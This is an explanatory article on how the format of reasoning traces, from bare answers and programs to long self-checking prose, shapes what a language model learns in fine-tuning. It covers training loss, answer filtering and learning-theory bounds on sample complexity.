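# How the format of reasoning traces changes what a language model learns in fine-tuning

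## Background: training a model on written-out reasoning

A reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. In one problem from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school-level word problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. A model can answer "72" straight away, or it can first write a trace saying that half of 48 is 24 and that 48 plus 24 is 72.

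Developers teach models to write reasoning traces by training them on thousands of solved problems. The solutions may be bare answers, short explanations, plans, programs, or several pages of exploring and checking, and this style is called the trace's format. Two copies of a model trained on the same problems in different formats can end up with very different abilities, and the ranking of the formats can change when the test problems differ from the training problems. Researchers still disagree about why.

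### Tokens and the training loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short units that are often words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and generates text one token at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The way text breaks into tokens can matter for arithmetic. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) put spaces between the digits of their addition problems so that each digit became its own token.

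A model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning is a further round of the same exercise on a much smaller set of examples, each of which pairs a question with the output that the developer wants. Let x be the question and y the desired output, a sequence of T tokens with the trace first and the answer last. The probability that the model assigns to the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

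$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the output tokens that come before position t. The loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, write it as the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the target tokens, averaged over the dataset D:

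$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

A token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model already gives it a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01, so the least probable tokens add the most. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the sum. At every position, the model predicts the next token from the example's preceding tokens, even if it would have written different ones.

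This sum gives the answer no special weight. The answer to a word problem takes up a few tokens, while the trace before it can run to thousands. In the training data that the company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the mathematics samples average 6,094 tokens, nearly all of them outside the answer. The loss also has no term for truth, so if a trace contains a false step, training makes that step more probable too. Even a trace that is correct throughout may be poor training material. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) lists missing steps, unnecessary elaboration and unfamiliar expression as faults that can make a trace unsuitable for teaching even when its final answer is correct.

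Researchers judge the model differently after training. They give it only the question, have it write its own trace and answer, and usually grade only the answer. A model can therefore become good at imitating a certain kind of trace without getting correspondingly better at answering correctly.

### Who writes the traces

People wrote the worked solutions in GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 math word problems described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). About 7,500 of the problems are for training, and each takes between two and eight steps to solve. The writers had instructions to explain their work as fully as they could, in whatever style came naturally to them. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave the high cost of writing many good explanations as a reason to look for a method that needed only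 a handful.

Most developers now have a model write the traces. The model that writes them is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. Researchers call this distillation, and the teacher is usually the stronger model. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from an intermediate version of its own reasoning model and added about 200,000 samples of other kinds. It then fine-tuned six smaller open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the combined data.

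A model can also learn from reasoning traces it wrote itself. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it attempt every problem in a training set. When it failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for a trace that led there. They fine-tuned the original model on the traces that reached the right answer, with the hints removed, then repeated the process using the improved model to write the traces. On a test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%, 12.5 points more than GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone.

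Some recent methods fall between these arrangements. In *TraceForge* (2026), the teacher supplies the answer and a separate generator writes the reasoning that leads to it. The generator is trained on traces from the student's family of models.

Developers usually discard traces that end in a wrong answer, whoever wrote them. Zelikman and colleagues explicitly based this filter on the assumption that traces leading to correct answers are of better quality than traces leading to incorrect ones. They also pointed out that the filter is close to a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a trace earns a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The filter is practical because a computer can check the answers. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, compared mathematical answers with the known solutions and ran the code for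 programming problems. Judging every step of a trace would require a person or another model, and either can be mistaken.

The filter can keep flawed reasoning and discard valid steps. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which a Google model reached the right answer and found that two had done so by coincidence. Chandra and colleagues point out that many of the traces developers discard are only partly wrong and contain valid steps.

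### Changing only the text in the middle

The basic experiment in this subject compares reasoning formats while holding fixed the problems, the starting model and the share of correct answers, since a difference in any of these could also make one student do better than another. Researchers take a set of questions with known answers and have a teacher solve each one in several formats. They remove the solutions with wrong answers, fine-tune a fresh copy of the same starting model on each version of the data, and give all the copies the same tests. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, ran this experiment with fourteen formats on the GSM8K training problems. Their students were two small Google models, the 1-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-3, and the 27-billion-parameter version wrote nearly all the traces.

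The loss function makes clear what varies in such an experiment. Call the trace r and the answer a. The loss on one example then splits into two parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(r, a \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x) \; - \; \log p_\theta(a \mid x, r)$$

The first term measures how well the student predicts the trace from the question, and the second measures how well it predicts the answer from the question and the trace. Without a trace, only $-\log p_\theta(a \mid x)$ is left, and the student has to predict the answer directly from the question. With a trace, predicting the answer may be almost trivial, because the last line of the reasoning often already states it, and the difficulty moves to the first term. Changing the trace's format therefore changes both terms, even though x and a stay the same.

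The control is good but imperfect. A teacher makes more mistakes in some formats than in others, so the filter removes different problems from each version of the data. Prasad and colleagues ended up with sets of about 6,200 to 7,500 examples, although they found no significant correlation between a set's size and the student's accuracy. Formats also differ in length, so the same number of examples can contain very different numbers of tokens.

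A related design changes the teacher instead of the instructions. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, had two reasoning models solve the same set of roughly 500,000 mathematics problems and kept only correct solutions from each. The two datasets differ in every way that the teachers' writing differs, so finding out which of those differences matters takes further experiments.

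### Two kinds of test

An in-distribution test uses new problems from the same source as the training problems, while an out-of-distribution test uses problems that differ from them in a known way. For example, Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. They used new sums of numbers with up to eight digits as the in-distribution test, and sums of numbers with nine or ten digits as the out-of-distribution test. A model that has learned long addition should be able to add the longer numbers, but one that has learned patterns specific to shorter numbers will fail. The models trained on sums without written-out steps failed the longer problems completely. Those trained to write out the steps got some of them right, and the larger models got more.

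In word problems, the known difference may be larger numbers or an irrelevant sentence added to the question. It may also be a change of subject. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on mathematics alone and then tested them on programming and graduate-level science.

In all these cases, "out of distribution" means outside the distribution of the fine-tuning data. A modern model will have seen plenty of code and science in pre-training, so a student that scores well in those subjects after fine-tuning on mathematics may have learned nothing new about them, only how to make better use of what it learned in pre-training. This doesn't undermine comparisons between formats, because every copy started from the same pre-trained model.

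### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In 2021 Nye and colleagues introduced the "scratchpad", fine-tuning models to write out the steps of long addition, polynomial evaluation and line-by-line execution of Python programs. On polynomials this raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%. Early in 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that very large models could do something similar without fine-tuning. Eight worked examples in the prompt were enough for Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, to set a new record on GSM8K, although the technique did not help small models. Within months, STaR used traces of this kind as training data. The next large change came in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had trained a precursor of that model by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and the required layout. During training, the precursor's traces grew to thousands of tokens and came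 to include checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches. Other groups could now fine-tune on such long traces, and they needed surprisingly few. In February 2025 Li, Cao and colleagues used 17,000 of them to raise a 32-billion-parameter model from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. By May, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveyed many datasets that paired mathematics and coding problems with validated traces from R1. A year later Li, Xi and colleagues described fine-tuning on long traces as a standard phase in building reasoning models.

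### Proposed explanations

Researchers have put forward five main explanations of why the text in the middle makes such a difference. They do not exclude one another.

- Extra computation at answer time: a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) a trace of T tokens raises the number of computations it can do one after another from that fixed depth to T.
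- A simpler mapping to learn: Prasad and colleagues propose that a good trace bridges the logical gap between question and answer, so that the student can fit the task with fewer adjustable parameters.
- Closeness to the student's own wording: Chandra and colleagues suggest that a student learns more readily from text that resembles what it would have written anyway.
- Reusable procedures: Ren and colleagues suggest that long traces contain general methods, such as backtracking and verification, which a student can carry over from one subject to another.
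- Consistent form regardless of meaning: drawing on experiments in which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models on traces that belonged to other problems, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) proposes that what helps may be a regular pattern for the model to fit, whatever the tokens mean to a human reader.

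## How the format changes the training data for the same problems

The human-written solution to the clip problem has two lines of working, 48/2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72, followed by the answer. Hugging Face's *Grade School Math 8K*, the information page for the GSM8K dataset, shows a second version with a question before each line, such as "How many clips did Natalia sell in May?" Prasad and colleagues kept the dataset's questions and answers but replaced the human working with outputs in fourteen formats. They print the clip problem in each kind of format to show what the student learns to imitate.

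### The clip problem in fourteen formats

- Bare answer: the whole output is "Answer: 72."
- Filler text: a stock sentence about thinking over the problem comes before the answer. It adds tokens but no reasoning.
- One equation: the output gives the total as 48 + 48/2 and goes straight to 72.
- Short prose: one or two sentences work out that 48/2 is 24 and that 48 + 24 is 72.
- Short prose with distractors (three formats): two, four or eight solutions to unrelated problems come before the short prose. In the version with four, the trace works through three people's travel speeds, some macarons, apple pies and a points record before it reaches the clips. After each one comes the remark "But wait, this is wrong. Let me try again."
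- Free prose: the teacher, Gemma-3 27B, explains the solution without a length limit. It calls the April sales A and the May sales M, writes M = A/2, and substitutes the numbers.
- Gemini prose: a stronger teacher, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, works through the problem in a numbered outline and then writes out the whole solution again.
- Plan and solve: the trace lists two steps, finding the May sales and adding the two months, and then carries them out.
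- Critical thinking: headed sections cover understanding the problem, listing assumptions, solving and checking. One listed assumption is that each friend bought a single clip.
- Repeated checking: the trace does the same short calculation but confirms the division, checks the addition in two stages, questions the one-clip assumption and then reviews everything again.
- Executed program: the output is a Python function, and an interpreter runs it to get 72.
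- Simulated program: the output is similar code followed by a line-by-line account of what each variable would hold, ending in "Answer: 72".

The study's repeated-checking format, "High Review Ratio CoT", is named after the review ratio, which Feng, Kempe and colleagues defined in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025). They had a language model label each passage of a trace as progress or review, where review means rereading, checking, restating or undoing earlier material without moving the solution forward. The review ratio is the share of a trace's characters in review passages. Among traces for the same question, those with less review were more often correct in most of the ten reasoning models they studied. These traces came from models that were already trained, so the comparison doesn't settle whether review is useful in training data.

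Without its comments, the executed program for the clip problem is five lines long:

```python
def solution():
    april_sales = 48
    may_sales = april_sales / 2
    total_sales = april_sales + may_sales
    return int(total_sales)
```

The number 72 appears nowhere in it.

### Length and the answer's share of the loss

The mean output ranges from 9.3 tokens for a bare answer to 879 for short prose with eight distractors. Each distractor adds about 98 tokens. Prasad and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter student for 6,000 steps on batches of eight examples in every format. Over a full run, the student therefore predicts about 450,000 output tokens when trained on bare answers and about 42 million when trained on short prose with eight distractors.

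Trace length also changes the answer's share of the loss, because the loss gives answer tokens no extra weight. If every token contributed equally, the 9-token answer line would make up all of the loss in the bare format, 10% in short prose, about 4% in free prose (which averages 222 tokens), and 1% with eight distractors. The executed program has no answer line, so the share is zero.

Other training sets are similarly lopsided. In *DICE* (2025), which trains small models to correct the output of larger ones, the training outputs for a set of competition problems have three parts with lengths in the ratio 25:135:1. The longest part, the reasoning, takes up 84% of the tokens. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) warns that the loss on a long trace can be so large that a wrong answer barely changes the total. To address this, it computes separate losses for the reasoning and the answer and gradually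 changes their weights during training. It also counts the marker that closes the reasoning as part of the answer, to encourage the model to deliberately stop reasoning.

However, the share of a trace's length that some tokens take up is only a rough guide to their share of the loss, because improbable tokens add the most. A formula in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) implies the same for the gradient, which measures how strongly an example pushes on the model's output scores. For the correct token, the gradient is the probability the model already gives that token, minus 1, so a token with a probability of 0.99 produces a push of only 0.01. Li and colleagues looked at each token's loss after fine-tuning on long traces and found a tail of high-loss tokens that included words important to the reasoning.

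In a short prose solution to the clip problem, the model does the arithmetic at the few tokens in the trace where 24 and 72 first appear. The answer line only repeats 72, so once the student has learned the layout, that line probably contributes even less to the loss than its share of the tokens.

### Familiar tokens, costly sequences

Before fine-tuning, researchers can measure how familiar a format is to the student by computing the probability that the student gives to each training output. Token perplexity expresses this per token. For an output y of T tokens it is

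$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 91 means that the student is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 91 equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean that it predicts every token with certainty. The sequence cost leaves out the division by T and measures how improbable the whole output is:

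$$C(y \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = T \cdot \log \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)$$

Prasad and colleagues call the average of C the "sequence KL divergence". A KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The data contain one output per question, which is treated as having probability 1, so the divergence equals the average of C.

Perplexity and total negative log-probability can rank formats in opposite orders. For the 4-billion-parameter student, bare answers have a perplexity of 91 and free prose has a perplexity of 1.84, so a typical token of free prose is far more predictable. But free prose has 24 times as many tokens, and its total negative log-probability is 162 nats, against 45 for a bare answer. The student's probability of reproducing the exact output is therefore roughly 10⁻⁷¹ for free prose and 10⁻²⁰ for a bare answer.

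The table lists Prasad and colleagues' measurements for this student in order of length. The answer's share is the length of a bare answer divided by the format's mean length. The estimated cost is the format's mean length times the natural logarithm of the perplexity.

| Format | Mean tokens | Answer's share of tokens | Token perplexity | Estimated cost | Reported sequence cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
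| Bare answer | 9 | 100% | 91.34 | 42 | 45 |
| Filler text | 23 | 40% | 59.06 | 95 | 123 |
| One equation | 43 | 22% | 6.84 | 82 | 90 |
| Short prose | 94 | 10% | 2.73 | 94 | 116 |
| Executed program | 189 | none | 1.77 | 108 | 131 |
| Free prose | 222 | 4% | 1.84 | 135 | 162 |
| Short prose, 2 distractors | 290 | 3% | 3.43 | 357 | 494 |
| Plan and solve | 333 | 3% | 1.77 | 190 | 250 |
| Simulated program | 388 | 2% | 1.67 | 199 | 258 |
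| Short prose, 4 distractors | 485 | 2% | 3.12 | 552 | 775 |
| Repeated checking | 547 | 2% | 2.63 | 529 | 728 |
| Critical thinking | 591 | 2% | 3.07 | 663 | 924 |
| Gemini prose | 651 | 1% | 1.90 | 418 | 572 |
| Short prose, 8 distractors | 879 | 1% | 2.86 | 923 | 1,315 |

The estimates are 8% to 30% too low. The formula is exact for a single output, but the estimates multiply two averages instead of averaging the products. This gives too low a result if longer outputs within a format also tend to have tokens that are more surprising on average. The estimates still account for most of the differences between formats.

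Neither measure isolates the difficulty of the mathematics. A student that gave equal probability to every whole number below 10,000 would have a loss of log 10,000, or about 9.2, on the number. The bare answer has a loss of 45, probably mostly because of its layout. A model fresh from pre-training gives a low probability to an output that opens with "Answer:" and stops right after the number, but fine-tuning can teach that layout within a few examples. The effect is clearer in the filler format, which is exactly 14 tokens longer than the bare answer on average, as one fixed sentence would be. Those tokens add 78 to the loss. If the sentence never changes, the student can soon predict it almost perfectly, and almost all the extra loss disappears.

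The measures also don't distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text. Eight distractors raise the perplexity of short prose only from 2.73 to 2.86, because a solution about apple pies is ordinary mathematical prose even in the middle of a problem about clips. Two distractors raise it more, to 3.43, probably because the repeated remark between distractors becomes easier to predict each time. The sequence cost rises steeply, but it rises for any long text, useful or not.

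Familiarity depends on the student as well as the format. For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, the perplexity is 236 for bare answers and 2.82 for free prose. Familiarity also varies between teacher models that receive no instructions about format. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected verified solutions to the same 1.89 million questions from three reasoning models. The solutions from AM-Thinking-v1 had lower perplexity and more varied lengths than the others, and the student trained on them scored highest. We can't tell from this comparison which of these differences led to the higher score.

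### What the student has to compute

Formats also differ in which part of the problem the student has to solve. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) divides solving problems of this kind into planning (extracting the quantities and writing down how they are related) and execution (carrying out the plan to get a value). For the clip problem, the plan is "add 48 and half of 48", and executing it gives 72.

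A student trained on bare answers has to plan the solution and do the arithmetic without writing down any steps. In the one-equation format, it writes the plan, 48 + 48/2, but still has to calculate 72 without writing an intermediate result. In short prose, it writes out both the plan and the arithmetic, including the 24 before using it in the addition. In the plan-and-solve and simulated-program formats, it also writes out both parts, but finishes the plan before starting the arithmetic.

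With an executed program, the student learns to translate a question into code, and the Python interpreter does the arithmetic. If Natalia had sold 4,800,316 clips in April instead of 48, only that number would change in the correct program. In every other format, the student would have to calculate the total, 7,200,474, itself. The executed program's test score, the highest of the fourteen on out-of-distribution problems, therefore differs from the others because it measures the student and the interpreter together.

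Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* for this reason. They argued that language models make arithmetic mistakes (especially with large numbers), can't reliably solve complicated equations, and are inefficient at repeating a step many times. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, its chance of getting 50 in a row right is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. A program can express all 50 additions in a short loop.

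Chen and colleagues also distinguished such programs from bare equations. A program breaks the calculation into steps, and its variable names, such as "april_sales", connect each quantity to the story. They tested the idea by prompting OpenAI's Codex with worked examples, without fine-tuning. On GSM8K, Codex scored 63.1% with prose and 71.6% with programs. Adding a calculator to the prose raised its score only to 65.4%, which suggests that code did more than prevent arithmetic slips. The calculator comparison is imperfect, though, because their procedure for finding and correcting calculations in the prose was rigid and missed some. The gap was much larger on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports that often involve numbers in the millions, where Codex scored 40.4% with prose and 64.5% with programs.

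### Which problems survive the answer filter

The answer filter leaves the formats with different subsets of the 7,473 training problems. The bare-answer and filler formats keep all the problems because they need no generated reasoning. Most of the others keep 7,000 to 7,200, the one-equation format keeps 6,700, and the executed program keeps only 6,200, a loss of about 17%. Since every run has the same number of steps, the student trained on programs trains on each remaining problem more often, an average of 7.7 times compared with 6.4 for bare answers.

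Prasad and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about −0.11 between set size and accuracy, with a p-value above 0.7. The executed program had the fewest examples and the best overall accuracy for both students, which makes it hard to argue that a larger set gave any format its advantage. But the correlation test has little power with only fourteen formats, where a rank correlation has to reach roughly 0.54 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. It also accounts only for how many problems are missing, and two sets of 6,700 problems can differ greatly in difficulty.

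A formula in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) shows how the filter changes the mix. Applied to a format f, with one attempt per problem, it implies

$$p_f(q) = \frac{p_0(q)\,\alpha_f(q)}{Z_f}$$

where $p_0(q)$ is the share of problem q in the original set, $\alpha_f(q)$ is the teacher's chance of solving it correctly in that format, and $Z_f$ is the teacher's average success rate. A problem gains weight if the teacher solves it more often than average and loses weight if the teacher solves it less often.

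Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. If the teacher solves 98% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones in free prose, the filter keeps 94% of the set, and hard problems make up 48% of what remains. If the teacher solves 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones by writing programs, the filter keeps 82.5%, and hard problems make up only 42%. These success rates are invented, but the resulting set sizes are close to the real ones.

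The effect is large in harder datasets. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used collection of filtered solutions to competition problems. The collection had no correct solution for 51.1% of the problems at the highest difficulty level. That level was the largest group in the original set but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found the same shift toward easier problems in models that reason about images. The original data were balanced across five levels of difficulty, but after filtering, the easiest level made up 51.1% of the examples and the hardest made up almost none. The model's solutions that passed the filter averaged 277 tokens, compared with 395 for the original ones, so filtering may also change the typical length of a trace.

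Tong and colleagues also showed that the mix of easy and hard problems matters even when the number of examples stays the same. They built sets of about 590,000 examples by having the teacher retry hard problems until each had enough correct solutions. Students trained on these sets did better across six mathematics tests than students trained on an ordinarily filtered set of equal size. Tong and colleagues note that the tilt toward easy problems is weaker on GSM8K, where a teacher can solve most problems. Any effect on Prasad and colleagues' comparison is therefore probably smaller. Retraining all fourteen students on only the problems that survived filtering in every format would test this directly.

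Restrictive formats may lose more problems from the training data because the format instructions make the teacher less accurate. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six open-weight models to answer questions in four structured formats, including JSON and LaTeX. The structured answers were significantly less accurate than free-form answers in 72 of 144 comparisons and significantly more accurate in only 4. The instructions alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and software that forced the output to follow the format's grammar lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the newer closed models in the study lost little or no accuracy. The study did not test Gemma, and a Python program is a different kind of format from JSON, so this is only a plausible explanation for the missing problems.

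A program with sound reasoning can also fail the filter. The program for the clip problem ends with int(), which cuts off everything after the decimal point. In Python, int(0.29 * 100) returns 28 because the computer stores 0.29 as a slightly smaller number. The dataset's answers also cause a few errors. After its makers repaired or removed disputed problems, contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems in a sample they solved again.

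Stricter filtering does not always produce better students. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which tested each stage of building a reasoning dataset, generated 63,200 solutions to mathematics questions and trained students on subsets of 31,600, chosen in different ways. Students trained on a random subset averaged 64.8% on mathematics tests, while those trained on a subset chosen through verification by a GPT model averaged 61.4%. This may be because verification removed difficult questions along with wrong answers, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

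A common way to recover the missing problems is to show the teacher the correct answer and ask for a trace that reaches it, as Zelikman and colleagues did in STaR. This restores the problem set but changes the traces. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model Qwen3-8B solve 935 problems with and without seeing the answer. They kept only the correct traces and fine-tuned a copy of the same model on each set. On 500 competition problems, the copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1%, almost the same as before fine-tuning, while the copy trained on traces written with the answer scored 78.9%.

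The traces written with the answer in view were shorter, but length did not explain the damage. When the researchers cut the other traces to matching lengths, the student still scored 95.0%. The clearest difference was that the answer first appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the traces written towards a known answer, compared with 26.6% of the others. Most of the harm came from the instruction to work towards the answer, since the student's score recovered to as much as 94.3% when the teacher could see the answer but had a neutral instruction. A filter that checks only the final answer would pass all of these traces.

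## What learning theory says about training on intermediate steps

When a student trains only on answers, many procedures can produce the answers in its training set, and some of them fail on other problems. A filter that checks only answers has the same limitation. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs, gives a way to calculate how much it helps to train on the steps as well.

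### Counting examples

Theorists treat learning as choosing one rule, or hypothesis h, from a fixed collection called the hypothesis class H. In the simplest setting, H contains the correct rule h⋆, which produced all the training data. The sample complexity is the number of examples the learner needs to choose, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis that gets at most a fraction ε of new problems wrong.

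Suppose the learner sees only answers. It discards every hypothesis that gets a training answer wrong and picks any of those that remain. A hypothesis with an error rate above ε survives one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Any of the |H| hypotheses might survive by luck, so we multiply by |H| and require the result to be at most δ. This gives

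$$m = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Halving the permitted error doubles the number of examples, while doubling the size of the class adds only ln 2 to the numerator.

### CoT information

A learner that sees traces can also discard any hypothesis that would have written a different trace. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much this helps. For the correct rule and one rival, they define

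$$I_D(h_\star, h) = -\ln P_{x \sim D}\left[h^{\mathrm{CoT}}(x) = h_\star^{\mathrm{CoT}}(x) \ \text{and}\ h^{\mathrm{e2e}}(x) = h_\star^{\mathrm{e2e}}(x)\right]$$

Here x is a problem drawn at random from the distribution D, $h^{\mathrm{CoT}}(x)$ is the trace that h writes for it, and $h^{\mathrm{e2e}}(x)$ is the answer (e2e stands for "end to end"). P is the share of problems on which the two rules agree in both trace and answer, so that a training example can't tell them apart. The CoT information of the whole class is the smallest value among hypotheses whose answers are wrong too often:

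$$I(\varepsilon; H) = \inf_{h \,:\, P[h^{\mathrm{e2e}}(x) \neq h_\star^{\mathrm{e2e}}(x)] > \varepsilon} I_D(h_\star, h)$$

It therefore depends on the bad hypothesis that is hardest to detect.

Take a wrong hypothesis that errs on 1% of answers but writes a different trace on half of all inputs, including all those where its answer is wrong. With answers alone, it agrees with the correct rule 99% of the time, and −ln 0.99 is about 0.01. With traces, it agrees only 50% of the time, and −ln 0.5 is about 0.69, or 69 times as much. To rule it out with 95% confidence, a learner needs 299 examples with answers alone and 5 with traces. (The ratio is 60 rather than 69 only because examples come in whole numbers.)

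The counting argument for answers also works for traces, except that each example now leaves a bad hypothesis standing with probability at most e^(−I). For a finite class, the sample complexity becomes

$$m = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon; H)}$$

If H has a million hypotheses and the one in the toy case is the hardest to detect, 25 examples with traces are enough, compared with about 1,670 without them.

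Altabaa and colleagues prove that the CoT information is never smaller than ε, so traces can't raise this sample complexity as long as the correct rule is in the class. They also prove that with fewer than ln(1/δ)/I examples, there is a probability of at least δ that some hypothesis with an error of ε or more fits every trace and answer. Answer-only examples, which are cheaper to collect, can replace some of the traces. In the toy case, adding 69 of them for each example with a trace would roughly halve the number of traces needed.

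The theory was tested on two small classes. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts the string if it finishes in a particular state. Its trace is the list of states it visits. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that learning the automaton's behaviour perfectly would take about 600 times fewer examples with traces than without. In simulated learning, the reduction was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. The reduction should grow with string length, because a longer run uses more of the automaton's transitions. Showing only the first part of each trace gave much of the benefit, with diminishing returns from the rest.

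In the other class, iterated linear thresholds, each hypothesis generates 16 binary digits, calculating each one from a weighted sum of the previous eight. The last digit is the answer. The predicted saving was about 6-fold and the measured saving about 5-fold. There was less room for improvement because even the most accurate wrong hypothesis gave wrong answers on about 5% of inputs.

### What happens as traces get longer

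These bounds treat a trace as a single object, but a language model writes it token by token, using the same parameters each time. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models this as a generator f that maps any text to a next token. Applying f T times, appending each new token to the text, produces T − 1 reasoning tokens and then a one-token answer.

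They measure the size of a class of generators by its VC dimension, d, because the class can be infinite. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s as outputs. They proved that, for a fixed error and confidence, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to d·T with answers alone and d·log T with traces. For a trace of 6,000 tokens, T is 6,000 and log₂ T is about 13.

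Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the dependence on length altogether for learning from traces. Their theorem covers any class of binary generators with a finite VC dimension and gives

$$m \le \frac{c}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where c depends on the class but not on T. With answers alone, they found no single rule. Take any growth rate r(T) that never decreases and for which r(T₁ + T₂) is at most r(T₁) + r(T₂), such as a constant, a logarithm, a square root (rounded up) or T itself. They construct a class whose sample complexity grows at that rate. How much traces save therefore depends on the task, and for some classes longer reasoning costs nothing extra even without them.

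One of the paper's examples illustrates the linear case. Each generator has its own infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. If the input is the beginning of that sequence, the generator outputs the next digit, and otherwise it outputs 0. Let T be 1,000 and suppose the correct sequence begins with a thousand 0s. The answer to a prompt of one 0 is digit 1,001 of the sequence, the answer to two 0s is digit 1,002, and so on up to digit 2,000 for a thousand 0s. Each answer reveals only one digit, and the digits have no pattern, so a learner trained on answers alone needs to see nearly all thousand prompts. But the trace for the longest prompt lists digits 1,001 to 2,000 in order, so a learner can get every answer from that one trace.

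The constant c can be exponentially large in d. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, November 2026) gives a simple method that needs only on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, the best possible for binary tokens. With this method, a long trace takes no more data to learn than a single token. The method trains several generators on random resamples of the data and picks each token by majority vote. The vote matters because a single generator that reproduces every training trace can still need a factor of log T more data, and ordinary fine-tuning produces a single model. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has a similar result for learners that receive examples one at a time, where traces again remove the dependence on length.

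### Parity: enough data, but no way to find the rule

Sample complexity doesn't count the computation needed to find a hypothesis that fits the data, which can be large, as in the parity problem. Each input is a list of values, all +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the values at certain secret positions. With 64 values and 32 secret positions, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of positions. Any two sets give different answers on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out a wrong set with probability one half. Even without traces, 65 examples are therefore enough to identify the right set with 95% confidence.

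Gradient-based training can still fail to learn parity. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) start from an earlier result that the variance of the average gradient across all possible sets of secret positions is at most F²/|H|, where F bounds the size of the model's own gradients and |H| is the number of possible sets. Because |H| is very large, the gradient is almost the same whichever positions are correct, and a tiny numerical error can hide the difference. They extend this result to finite training sets and prove that a learner trained on answers alone, using slightly inaccurate gradients, needs a large number of steps.

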